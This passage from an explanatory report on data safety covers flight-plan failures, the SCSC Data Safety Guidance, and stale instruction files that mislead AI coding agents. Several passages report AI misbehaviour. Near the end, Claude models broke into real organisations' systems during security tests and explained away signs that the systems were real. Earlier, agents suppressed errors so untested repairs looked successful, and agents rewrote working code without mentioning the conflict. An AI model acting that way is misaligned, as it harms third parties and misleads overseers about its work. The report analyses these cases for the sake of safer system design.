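A simple rule is to make a check when the probability of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose that it costs £10 for someone to verify a record from the example above:

| Record | Probability that it is bad | Verify it if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5% | £220 |
| Not yet screened | 0.1% | £10,000 |
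| Screened and not flagged | 0.005% | About £196,000 |

The rule holds only if the check always finds the error in time to prevent the loss. If it succeeds only half the time, the possible loss must be twice as large to justify the check. Any delay or new errors that the check causes must also be counted against it.

NATS told the panel that about 200 extra staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could manually provide 80% of FPRSA-R's capacity during the busiest seven months. The system had failed once in five years at a cost of £75 million to £100 million, so the staff would cost less than the average annual loss of £15 million to £20 million. However, NATS said that typing in so many plans would cause too many errors to be safe, and the panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the expense.

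The calculation is also weak because it estimates the failure rate from a single event. A standard 95% confidence interval for one failure in five years runs from about one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. At the lowest rate, the average loss is no more than £0.5 million a year, and the extra staff would not be worth the money.

When the probability of failure is unknown, it helps to calculate the break-even rate first. Assuming they prevented the whole loss, the extra staff would pay for themselves if such failures happened more often than about once every seven to nine years. Engineers may be able to judge whether failures are more frequent than that without knowing the exact rate. Here the plausible rates fall on both sides of break-even, so the calculation doesn't show whether the extra staff would be worth their cost. A cheap precaution is then more attractive because it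 is worth its cost even if failures are very rare. Quarantining single plans would probably have been such a precaution.

NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for its delays in 2023, while airlines and passengers bore most of the cost. A precaution can therefore be worth far more to the public than to the company that pays for it, which is a good argument for the panel's recommendation on incentives.

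Extreme losses cause a different problem. Under the rule, a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion counts as a loss of £1,000. That may suit an insurer with thousands of similar risks, but not a company that the loss would bankrupt. If an error could kill thousands of people, the result depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Changing the estimate from one in a million to one in 10,000 makes a check worth 100 times as much. If the loss is large enough, the rule will justify almost any check, however slow, unless the calculation also includes the harm that delay can do. Engineers can instead set a maximum failure rate, as the railway standard on the Cambrian line did, though they still need evidence that the system meets it.

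### Four ways to respond to doubt

Once a system has reason to doubt its data, it can stop everything, set one item aside, use a safe value instead or ask a person. The best choice in one of the 2023 cases would have been a poor one in the other:

| Response | UK flight plans | Moon lander |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Safe but very expensive, and what FPRSA-R did | Not possible for long, because hovering uses fuel |
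| Set one item aside | Cheap, and what the 2018 software would have done | Disastrous, because the software set aside the sensor it needed |
| Use a safe value | None available, because controllers need the real route | None available, because errors in either direction are dangerous |
| Ask a person | Practical, because staff already corrected rejected plans | Difficult, because the fuel was running out |

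Stopping makes sense when it is safe and the fault may be widespread. It is also simple to program, which has some value in an emergency. But a system whose backup runs the same code should not be designed to stop completely over one item of data.

Setting an item aside works when the rest of the system can do without it for a while. The software could have set aside one flight plan among hundreds, provided that somebody entered it before the aircraft arrived and the software also held back any later amendments to it. A fairly simple limit would address NATS's worry that many plans might be faulty. The software could set aside individual plans but stop if, say, more than five failed within ten minutes. The lander should have rejected its sensor only temporarily and tested it again as new readings came in.

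A safe value exists only where an error in one direction does little harm. A train that loses its speed restriction data can run slowly until someone restores it. A lander has no equivalent safe value, because it wastes fuel if its software underestimates the altitude and may hit the ground too fast if the software overestimates it. The 2023 lander's software fell back on its own altitude estimate, which was already wrong.

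Asking a person works only if people can keep up. At 800 plans an hour, the detector in the example would flag about 17, well within the 60 that NATS staff could enter by hand. If it wrongly flagged 10% of good plans, it would send them about 80 an hour, and the backlog would grow. People also learn to dismiss warnings when too many are false, as may have happened before the Minab strike. The person asked also needs to know which item is in doubt and why. On 28 August the engineers had an alarm and an error log, but for more than four hours they didn't know that a single flight plan was the cause.

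## Safety engineering guidance on data

Organisations cannot check every stored value with equal care, so they need a way to decide which data matters most and how to check it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) provides a method in its *Data Safety Guidance*, which reached version 4.0 in February 2026. The guidance applies to any industry and treats data separately from hardware and software.

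### Who wrote it and what conformance means

A working group within the Club writes the guidance. The group first met in January 2013 because its members thought existing safety standards and practices did not deal with data well enough, according to its web page, SCSC's *Data Safety Initiative*. Its chair, Mike Parsons, is a safety engineer who works on hospital systems. Companies including Rolls-Royce, Thales and NATS have hosted its meetings.

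Version 4.0 of the guidance has three volumes. Volume 1 sets out what an organisation must do to claim that it conforms. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026) explains how to do it, and SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 3)* (2026) gives the background and reasons.

Volume 1 contains 50 objectives. Forty-seven use "shall", so the organisation must have evidence that it met them. The other three use "should", so an organisation may depart from them if it understands and documents the consequences and gets approval. A claim of conformance therefore shows that people did certain work and kept records of it, but doesn't certify that the data is true.

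An organisation needs to make such a claim only if another standard or its own procedures require one. If an existing standard has rules on data, those rules take precedence unless the regulator or whoever is responsible for safety agrees otherwise.

Version 3.7, published a year earlier, had only 14 objectives. The working group intends that anyone who conforms to version 4.0 also conforms to the earlier versions. However, version 3.7 required a review of past accidents involving data, while version 4.0 says only that an organisation "should" carry one out. A project with an approved reason for skipping the review could therefore conform to version 4.0 but not to version 3.7.

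### Six principles

The first five principles adapt a set that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly published for software in 2013, and the working group added the sixth. In plain words, they are:

1. Work out how data could contribute to each hazard, and write safety requirements for the data.
2. Preserve the purpose of those requirements as designers turn them into more detailed ones.
3. Produce evidence that the system and its data meet the requirements.
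4. Look for hazards in the way the system uses its data, and deal with them.
5. Match the strength of the evidence to the risk.
6. Keep all of this up to date whenever the data, the system or its use changes.

The Cambrian project broke the second principle by failing to carry the need for separate data routes into the software requirements. The sixth principle would have required ispace to reconsider its altitude filter when it changed the landing site.

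The fourth principle applies even when the data is correct. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives the example of a ship's electronic chart that drops small features when the user zooms out. In a similar case in 2008, the ferry *Pride of Canterbury* struck a charted wreck that its crew's display settings would have hidden.

Under the third principle, designers can either show that the data has the required properties before the system uses it, or build a system that copes safely with data that lacks them.

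### What data can lose

Volume 1 lists 24 properties of data. A hazard typically arises when data loses one of them, and the intended use determines what counts as a loss. A bridge table that is a month old may be recent enough for planning next year's repairs but not for a truck about to cross. Seven of the properties matter most for operational agents:

| Property | Meaning | Example of its loss |
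|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is correct, true and unaltered | Six wrong signs in Hitomi's thruster table |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | The lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line |
| Consistency | All the data follows the same conventions, such as units | Mars Climate Orbiter, lost after two software teams used different units |
| Timeliness | The data is as up to date as its use requires | The target record for the Minab school |
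| Traceability | Someone can follow the data back to its source | Post Office accounts whose shortfalls branch managers could not trace |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the data and show that it is correct | A hospital scanner setting that gave 206 patients about eight times the intended radiation |
| Fidelity | The data matches the real thing | An assumption that the Earth turns exactly 360 degrees in 24 hours, which made the Gemini V spacecraft land 80 miles short |

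The properties overlap. The Safety-Critical Systems Club classes the Gemini error mainly as a loss of accuracy but says it could also count as a loss of fidelity. The label matters less to an engineer than whether the list helps them think of the problem.

Version 4.0 adds a property called clarity. Data lacks clarity if the people who need it don't know that it exists or where to find it. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was such a case.

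Another fairly recent addition is that there should be neither too much data nor too little. In 2020 a team used the Club's list of prompts to study a system's hazards. They recognised that the system would detect and reject bad data, but did not consider what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. The Moon lander failed in much this way in 2023, although the readings it kept rejecting were correct.

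### The record of incidents

Volume 3 includes a chapter on accidents and incidents in which data may have played a part. The list in version 3.7 has 38 entries, which the working group collected and labelled with the properties lost. Most come from aviation, shipping and medicine, but the range is wide:

- In England, 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests were missing from the totals for about a week in 2020 because software silently discarded them during an import.
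- A prison in Washington State released more than 2,000 offenders early over 13 years because a software update miscalculated their sentences.
- In 2002, artillery shells landed more than a mile off target at Fort Drum and killed two soldiers, after a change in the position of the guns led to targeting errors.

The oldest entry on the list is the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where the French judged the English longbow by their experience of crossbows. The list includes the Cambrian failure but not Hitomi. It is useful for seeing what can go wrong, but it isn't a representative sample, so readers can't use it to estimate how often bad data causes accidents.

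Faulty data was also often only one of several causes. In 2010 an infant died at Advocate Lutheran Hospital after someone entered wrong information in an electronic order for an intravenous drip. Staff had also turned off the automatic alerts, and the bag had the wrong label.

### From a risk to an assurance level

Version 3.7 describes the process in detail, and the working group says version 4.0 leaves it substantially the same. The process has four phases, adapted from the general risk management standard ISO 31000. An organisation establishes the context, identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides what to do about them. It repeats the process when the system or its data changes.

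In the first phase, the organisation lists its "data artefacts", meaning any items or collections of data worth considering separately. It can also answer eight questions about how much risk the data poses to the organisation itself. The answers produce a rating from 0 to 4, where 0 means no further work is required.

A worked example shows a weakness in this rating. A manufacturer and a health organisation each assess the same patient record system. The manufacturer scores 26 points, for a rating of 2, and the health organisation scores 43, for a rating of 3. Ten of the 17 points between them come from the question about responsibility, because the manufacturer plans to sell the system on terms that make its client responsible for patient safety. Such a contract lowers the manufacturer's rating without making any patient safer, and the rating influences how much work the manufacturer does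 on its data.

In the second phase, engineers look for risks in two ways. They can start with each function of the system and ask what data it needs, or start with the data and ask what would happen if it lost each property wholly or partly, or arrived too early or too late.

In the third phase, each risk gets a data safety assurance level from 0 to 4. A level states how rigorous the argument for the data's safety must be. It is not a failure rate, unlike the target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours on the Cambrian line, because nobody may know the failure rate for errors in data. The default levels depend on severity and likelihood:

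| Worst credible harm to people | High likelihood | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: one or two minor injuries | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate: several minor injuries or one serious | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Significant: many minor injuries or a few serious | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Major: a number of serious injuries or one death | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths | 4 | 4 | 3 |

To estimate the likelihood that a data error will cause an accident, assessors consider five things: how directly the error would lead to one, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people or systems can prevent, detect and correct errors. They rate each one high, medium or low and use the lowest rating, because one effective barrier can be enough to prevent an accident. They may count a barrier only if it is in place.

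The likelihood is high for the truck from the first section because it relies entirely on its table, a wrong limit leads directly to a dangerous crossing, and nothing else checks the limit. The table needs level 4 both on a busy road, where other vehicles might be on the bridge and several people could die, and on a quiet road, where at most one person could die. Adding a camera that reads the weight limit sign would reduce the likelihood to medium, which lowers the level to 3 on the quiet road but leaves it at 4 on the busy one.

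Using the lowest rating is risky if assessors count checks that aren't independent. The likelihood is low if "many other people / systems" check the data. Ten agents that all read the same table might seem to meet this condition, which would cut the quiet road's level from 4 to 2, but they add no protection if the table is wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club does explain that a second, independent source makes a system less dependent on the first. Assessors should require the same independence of every check they count.

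In the final phase, the organisation can avoid, accept, transfer or reduce the risk. Transferring it, for example by buying insurance, changes who pays if a bridge collapses but does not protect the people on it.

### Choosing checks for the bridge table

If the organisation decides to reduce the risk, it can use a catalogue of techniques. Engineers look up the type of data, the properties it needs and its assurance level, and the catalogue shows whether each technique is recommended, highly recommended or neither.

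The truck's table is reference data, which is one of the 25 categories in the guidance but not one of the five that the catalogue covers. The Safety-Critical Systems Club encourages users to add categories. Until someone adds reference data, the closest match is probably "dynamic" data, which a system processes while it is running.

The right check depends on how the incorrect bridge limit of 48 got into the computer. A clerk's typing error is a loss of integrity and fidelity, an outdated limit is a loss of timeliness, and a missing row is a loss of completeness. Looking up the wrong bridge falls under the fourth principle, because the hazard comes from how the system uses the data.

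At level 4, the catalogue highly recommends all five of the checks below:

| Check | Clerk's typing error | Outdated limit | Missing row, default used | Wrong bridge looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum calculated after entry | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it only if the row disappeared later | Misses it |
| Range check | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Expiry date on each limit | Misses it | Finds it if the date has passed | Misses it | Misses it |
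| Cross-check with the bridge owner's current record | Finds 18 | Finds 18 | Finds 18 | Finds 18 if the query uses a unique bridge number |
| Comparison of each entry with the actual bridges | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it, because the entries are right |

The cross-check finds 18 only if the owner's record is right and independent of the truck's table. Until someone resolves a mismatch, the truck can use the lower limit.

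The catalogue's priorities suit this error fairly well. It recommends comparisons with other sources and with the real world from level 1, but checksums only from level 2. Assessors can still misuse it by noting that the table needs integrity, choosing a checksum because it protects integrity, and doing nothing more.

### What a checksum shows

A checksum is a short number calculated from a piece of data. Software stores it with the data, calculates it again later and compares the two. A toy version adds up the digits and keeps the last digit of the total. For bridge number 17 with its true limit of 18 tonnes, the sum is 1 + 7 + 1 + 8 = 17, so the checksum is 7.

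Suppose the clerk types 48 instead. The sum becomes 1 + 7 + 4 + 8 = 20, and the computer stores a checksum of 0. Each time the truck reads the entry, it calculates 0 again and finds a match. If a disk fault later changed 48 to 98, the sum would be 25, and the new result, 5, would reveal the change. A match shows that 48 is what the computer stored, but not whether 48 is the right figure for the bridge.

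It matters who calculates the checksum, because a checksum can catch only errors made after it is calculated. If the bridge's owner calculates it and sends a 7 with the record, the clerk's entry will produce a 0 and the software can reject it. But if the owner's engineer had already written 48 on the form, the owner would send a 0 and the error would pass.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club says engineers can largely discount undetected corruption if a strong checksum stays with the data throughout processing. Some systems lose this protection when they convert messages to another format and discard the original checksum. A checksum may also not help when a message arrives late.

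Corrupted data can pass error checks if there is enough of it. The Club describes a failed component that filled a high-speed data link between safety-critical systems with random noise. The designers had intended the error checks for occasional faults, and several noise messages a second happened to pass them, with potentially lethal results. In a hypothetical case, a link delivers 200,000 random messages a second, each with a 16-bit checksum. The checksum has 65,536 possible values, so each message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of carrying the right one, and about three messages a second will look valid.

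### Binding rules in aviation and rail

Some industries have stricter rules for particular kinds of data. In 1998 the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-200A/ED-76, a standard for processing aeronautical data, and in 2015 they replaced it with DO-200B/ED-76A. Regulators use the standard when they approve companies that supply navigation databases.

The 1998 standard defined integrity more narrowly than the guidance does. Under the standard's definition, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's glossary reproduces, data has integrity if nothing has corrupted or altered it since its original entry or latest authorised amendment. The truck's value of 48 has full integrity by that definition, but not by the Club's own, because the value isn't true. A supplier could honestly promise a truck operator a table with full integrity, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the limits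 in the table were correct.

Aviation treats checking whether data is true as a separate task, called validation. In the 1998 standard, this includes checking that a value fully applies to the thing it is labelled as describing. Finding out whether 48 tonnes is a safe limit for bridge 17 is validation. A 2010 EU regulation defined verification as checking the output of a process against its inputs and the applicable rules, which covers comparing the clerk's entry with the engineer's form.

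International aviation rules also classify data as routine, essential or critical, depending on how likely it is that using a corrupted value would put an aircraft at severe risk of catastrophe. As with the Club's assurance levels, more dangerous errors justify more work, but these classes are specific to aviation and apply to defined items such as the position of a runway threshold.

The European railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, has separate rules for application data, which adapts a general product to one site, for example by describing the track layout around a station. Engineers have to plan how to prepare this data, then check and test it as thoroughly as the system's safety integrity level requires. These rules would probably have done little to protect the temporary speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, because signallers entered those while the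 railway was operating.

### Does the guidance prevent accidents?

The working group expects its guidance to make harm from data less likely. This is plausible, because several of the failures in earlier sections came from omissions that organisations following the guidance would look for. However, the incident list can't be used to test this, because more than half of its entries predate the first draft in January 2014, and it doesn't record which organisations followed the guidance or what accidents they avoided.

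NATS hosted meetings of the working group in 2017 and 2018, and its flight plan system failed in 2023. One failure is weak evidence of whether the guidance works, particularly as NATS is not known to have applied it to that system. A better test would be to give assessors the original designs of systems that later failed, mixed with designs of systems that did not, and see whether those using the guidance found more of the faults than those without it. The assessors would have to be unfamiliar with the failures, since hindsight makes a missing check look obvious.

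The effort required is also uncertain. Fifty objectives require a lot of documents, and people can produce a document without finding the error, as happened in the Cambrian project's safety reviews.

### When an agent can read anything

The guidance works best when an organisation can list its data and say who owns each item. The truck's table has a fixed set of columns, a supplier and a known purpose. An AI agent may instead search a company's files or the internet and act on a page that nobody expected it to find.

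Such pages are still within the scope of the guidance, which covers more than numbers and well-structured data. One of its categories is "instructional" data, which tells users how to operate a system. Volume 2 also has two chapters on AI and machine learning. In version 3.7, the appendix on machine learning discussed topics such as the coverage and diversity of training data and hallucinations, where a model produces false information. Another appendix covered broad risks of AI, including job losses and dependence on the technology. The working group plans to say more about large language models in future editions.

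The guidance is hard to apply in practice to an agent that reads freely. Volume 1 requires organisations to identify their data artefacts, link risks to them and assign assurance levels. An organisation could list "web pages" as a single artefact, but a road authority's closure notice and an anonymous forum post would then get the same level. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recognises that combining data from several sources can leave it without an owner in the traditional sense. It suggests that the owner of the whole system may take responsibility and pass formal requirements back to the suppliers. This could work with a few suppliers under contract, but the system owner has no contract with an anonymous forum user.

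The second option under the third principle is more promising, because it allows a system to use imperfect data if it can do so safely. An operator could let the agent read anything but limit what it may do based on unassured information. The truck could stop because of a forum post saying that the bridge is weak, but even if a post said that the bridge can carry 48 tonnes, the truck could cross only if an assured table supported it or the bridge's owner gave permission.

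This rule suits a truck better than a Moon lander, because a truck can safely stop. It also requires a way to determine which source a decision rests on. A language model may combine an official manual, an old email and a web page in one answer, and may misreport which source it used. It is therefore safest to enforce the rule outside the model, in ordinary software that reads the assured limit itself and blocks the crossing if the truck is too heavy.

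## Outdated instructions: Amazon's internal wiki and coding agents' instruction files, 2026

A written procedure contains facts about the world as well as instructions. "Run the tests in the folder tests/ifds" is useful only if that folder exists and holds the right tests. If a programmer moves the tests, the instruction becomes stale. Procedures are therefore reference data, like the weight limits in the truck's table, even though they are written as orders.

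An experienced employee may know that a page is out of date, but an AI agent often knows little about a particular system beyond what it reads. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI load a project's instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session. Other AI tools search wikis and runbooks (step-by-step guides to handling faults).

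### The advice from an old wiki page

Amazon's shopping website and app failed several times in early March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes one failure of nearly six hours, during which customers could not complete purchases or see prices. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the site had four severe incidents in a week.

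In a blog post, Amazon says that in one of the incidents an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The tool only gave advice, and a person carried out the change. The company calls this user error and says its own systems let the error spread further than it should have. It has since updated its internal guidance.

The Financial Times attributes a larger role to AI. It saw a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper also found that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

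These accounts conflict less than they seem. The note covered months, while Amazon's denial covers a few outages within about a week. A change can also be "AI-assisted" without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer asks a tool for advice.

The Financial Times says the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Roytburg cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which the executive Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

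Amazon also says the retail incidents did not involve AWS, whose October 2025 outage came from fixed automation. The Financial Times had separately linked AI coding tools to two smaller incidents at AWS. Amazon calls the claim that the second of these incidents affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon has not said what the wiki page said, how long it had been wrong, what the engineer changed or which outage resulted. Roytburg's headline connects the advice with the website's six-hour crash, but Amazon attributed that crash to a faulty "software code deployment", which may or may not have involved the wiki's advice.

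It is also unclear from the word "inferred" whether the page contained a wrong instruction that the tool repeated, or the tool drew a conclusion that the page did not support. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI. That is fair if the page would have misled anyone who opened it. It is less fair if the tool's answer left out signs of the page's age, such as an old date or the name of a retired system, because an engineer reading the answer would need them to judge how old the source was.

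### A test command that tests nothing

Outdated instructions are common in software projects. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran a checker designed for ordinary documentation on the AI instruction files of 356 projects. In 23.0% of the projects, it flagged references to code that no longer seemed to exist. The checker can't show whether such a reference misleads an agent.

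Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested this with three real outdated lines from active open-source projects. One gave a command for running tests, another the location of some code, and the third the steps for adding a component. Each was correct until developers moved the files it named, and each stayed in the instruction file through at least two later edits.

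The researchers wrote 22 tasks, each asking the agent to fix a bug. They ran every task with the line left stale, corrected or removed, and repeated each version five to seven times. Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did all the tasks in Claude Code, which made 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
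| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The code location did no harm because none of the tasks needed it. Every fix in the first group ended with running tests, so almost every agent used the old command. When the researchers removed the component steps, some agents still guessed the old folder from the project's structure.

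The test command failed, but Claude Code recorded it as successful. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit status, which is zero for success and something else for an error. The testing tool, pytest, could not find the old folder, so it ran no tests and returned an error. But the agents had sent its output through "tail" or "head", small programs that keep only the last or first few lines. By default, the exit status of such a chain is that of its last program, which had run without error and returned zero.

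In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, the agent made at least one such call that ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its repair was one of these calls. The printed output showed that no tests had run, and the agents usually read it and tried again. But in 16 of the 38 Haiku runs that used the old path, the agent had suppressed error messages. An automatic system that checked only the exit status would have accepted an untested repair.

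### What the detour cost and who heard about it

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the file they had. Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this difference exploratory, and it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any effect. Deleting the command from the file did not reduce Sonnet's tool calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

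Two extra calls are a small loss in one session, but the file stays wrong. If 1,000 later sessions each lost two calls, they would lose 2,000 in total, while correcting the line takes one short edit.

The project's developers would seldom have learned that the instructions needed correcting. The agent mentioned the mismatch in its final reply to the user in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path. Sonnet accounted for 17 of these, all in the 20 test-command runs where the bug report named the faulty function. It usually encountered the bad command in those runs while checking its repair. Sonnet never mentioned the mismatch in the other 20 test-command runs, where it encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug.

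No agent proposed correcting the outdated line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was only to fix a bug, so leaving the files alone wasn't disobedience. In some replies, Haiku pointed out other outdated passages and explained that it had left them alone because changing them wasn't part of the task. An agent that rewrote its own instructions without asking could do more damage than an old folder name. Mentioning the outdated line in the reply would have taken one sentence and avoided that risk.

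The experiment covers two models from one company, three outdated lines and mostly small bugs, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. The way the test failed does not depend on the model and could mislead a human programmer too.

### Why agents follow the file when the code disagrees

An outdated coding convention in an instruction file produces no error, whereas an outdated path eventually fails because the folder is missing. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

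The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to developers training models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns. This protects agents from instructions planted in a web page, such as an instruction to ignore the user, because the agent reads the page through a tool. But the agent also reads code through a tool, while it receives the instruction file as instructions, so it ranks the file above the code the file describes.

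The researchers tested this by adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the code wherever the two disagreed and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. This supports the explanation, though a clear order might have worked for other reasons.

The added sentence is not a safe general rule. In all 40 projects the researchers treated the file as the outdated source, but a team may write down a new convention before converting the old code. The agent would see the same conflict, and the added sentence would lead it to preserve the practice the team wants to abandon. Without some sign of which source is newer, following the file and reporting the conflict is defensible, but rewriting working code without mentioning the conflict is much harder to defend.

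The explanation also doesn't apply directly to Amazon's wiki, because an AI tool that searches a wiki receives the page as a tool return, which ranks lower. But laboratory tests show that agents often trust false tool returns too.

### One developer's 118 failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) lists 118 agent failures in a private collection of documents and small programs for job hunting, language study and personal administration. Three AI agent tools edited the collection daily for six weeks in September and October 2026. Stale documentation, or "drift", was the largest class of failure, with 48 cases (40.7%).

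That ranking depends on how hard the developer looked for each kind of failure. Two full audits on 14 October produced 35 of the 48 drift cases. Without those 35, drift accounts for 13 of 83 failures, fewer than the 20 in which an agent stated a wrong fact. The audits may have revealed a problem that daily work had hidden, but the developer did not search as thoroughly for other kinds of failure.

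The evidence that drift returns is more convincing. Each time Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added an automatic check for one form of drift, another form appeared within nine days. After the check for files that must change together, the next problem was wrong counts, and then references to renamed programs.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five past failures on Sonnet 5.5, restoring the files as they were just before each fix. In the one drift case, the agent had to add a new "skill", a file of instructions for a particular task. Other documents stated how many skills there were. Without the automatic check, the agent left at least one of these counts wrong in all three runs. In both runs that finished the task with the check, it blocked the change from being saved and listed the wrong lines and the true count, and the agent corrected them.

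In a third run with the check, the agent declined the task because of a date mismatch in the experiment itself. A sensible rule required agents to stop and ask before non-essential work if a deadline was near. The restored files contained old deadlines, but the agent took the current date from the computer's clock and concluded that the deadlines were imminent.

The difference between three failures out of three and none out of two is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The check's success is still believable because the mechanism is simple. A program counted the files and blocked any change in which the stated number differed from the count.

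The overall percentages deserve less weight because one person designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose which failures to replay and settled disagreements about how to classify them. The record also omits mistakes that this person corrected in conversation without logging. It shows what can go wrong in one heavily automated collection of documents, but it does not measure how often drift affects a company with many developers.

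### Keeping procedures current

A program can check some statements in a procedure, such as whether a folder exists or how many files it contains. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that coding tools flag missing paths when they load an instruction file, treat "no tests ran" as a failure, and report an error from any program in a chain. They did not test these suggestions, but each addresses a step where their agents went wrong.

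Vasilopoulos (2026), in *Codified Context*, used a broader warning after outdated documents had at least twice led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. At the start of each session, a program warns the agent about parts of the code that have changed while the document describing them has not. This can catch an outdated explanation even when every path it mentions still exists, but many code changes don't affect the explanation, so some warnings will be false.

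An AI model can also compare documents with one another. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three Claude models each audit a set of files three times. The files contained 47 known outdated statements. The best model, Sonnet 5.5, found about half of them in a single audit, and its three audits together found 30. At least 93% of the findings in every audit were correct, so a person would spend little time on false alarms. All nine audits missed the same 12 statements, so repeating an audit helps less than it would if each run missed different statements.

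The models did best at finding outdated statements that another, current file contradicted. Together the nine audits found 30 of these 37 statements, but just two of the five that a reader could detect only from the change history. The test probably overstates how well the audits work, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 outdated statements.

### Correcting the runbook when a ticket closes

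An incident is a good moment to correct a procedure, because someone has just found out what works. A team at AWS built a system for this, which D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model well behind today's. When a support ticket arrived, an agent searched the runbook and posted advice. In the second half of the 17-week study, another step began when the ticket closed:

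1. The agent compared its first advice with what the engineers had actually done.
2. It treated any difference as a possible gap in the runbook and suggested an edit.
3. An engineer could turn the suggestion into a proposed change, which went through the same kind of review as new code.

During the review, the engineers discarded at least one mistaken suggestion. The agent had suggested checking a log file that did not exist, because it had generalised from another service's runbook.

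The study does not show that the system kept the runbook more current. D'Antonio and Xie report a total of 28 proposed changes, but their weekly tables list 28 in the first phase and 21 in the second. With 77 tickets in the first phase and 155 in the second, the rate fell from 0.36 changes per ticket to 0.14 after the agent began suggesting edits. It may have fallen because the engineers had twice as many tickets and less time to write, or because the earlier changes had filled the most obvious gaps. D'Antonio and Xie also report that tickets closed faster over time, but in their tables the average time to close an automatic alarm ticket rose from 4.2 days in the first phase to 4.7 in the second.

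### When an agent's mistake becomes the reference

Suppose an agent advises restarting a server, and the fault clears for another reason. The engineer closes the ticket, and the agent proposes adding the restart to the runbook. If a reviewer accepts it, the next agent will find the restart in both the runbook and the old ticket. Because both records come from the same wrong guess, their agreement is not independent evidence that the restart works.

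D'Antonio and Xie warn against letting an agent read its own feedback directly, because it may convince itself of a bad solution. Their own system included a searchable store of earlier replies to tickets, so designers can easily create this problem without meaning to. Human review stops an agent from reinforcing its own mistakes only if the reviewer looks beyond the ticket. A reviewer can quickly check whether a log file exists, but may have to reproduce the fault to learn whether a restart fixed it.

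It would help to label each entry with its origin and the evidence for it, and to keep an agent's suggestions out of the searchable runbook until someone has tried them. D'Antonio and Xie fear that reviewers will start to ignore proposals if there are too many, and recommend combining small corrections into one weekly change.

Their agent had no function for finding obsolete passages to delete. Over the 17 weeks, the team's documentation grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, and somebody has to keep each added procedure current.

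## A false description of the environment: Claude models in misconfigured security tests, 2026

In a group of security tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access when they did. This description was false from the start, unlike the old folder names in coding agents' instruction files, which had once been correct. In four incidents, a Claude model broke into real organisations' computer systems while trying to finish an exercise.

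Anthropic has given two different accounts of the incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, mainly described an operational failure that had left the models with a false belief. Six weeks later, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* also faulted the models for explaining away signs that the systems were real and for risking harm to complete a task.

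### The exercises and the four incidents

The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges, a common way to measure hacking skill. Testers hide secret information, the flag, on a machine in a fictional scenario, and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that normally stop Claude from hacking, to find out what the underlying model can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach anybody else's computers.

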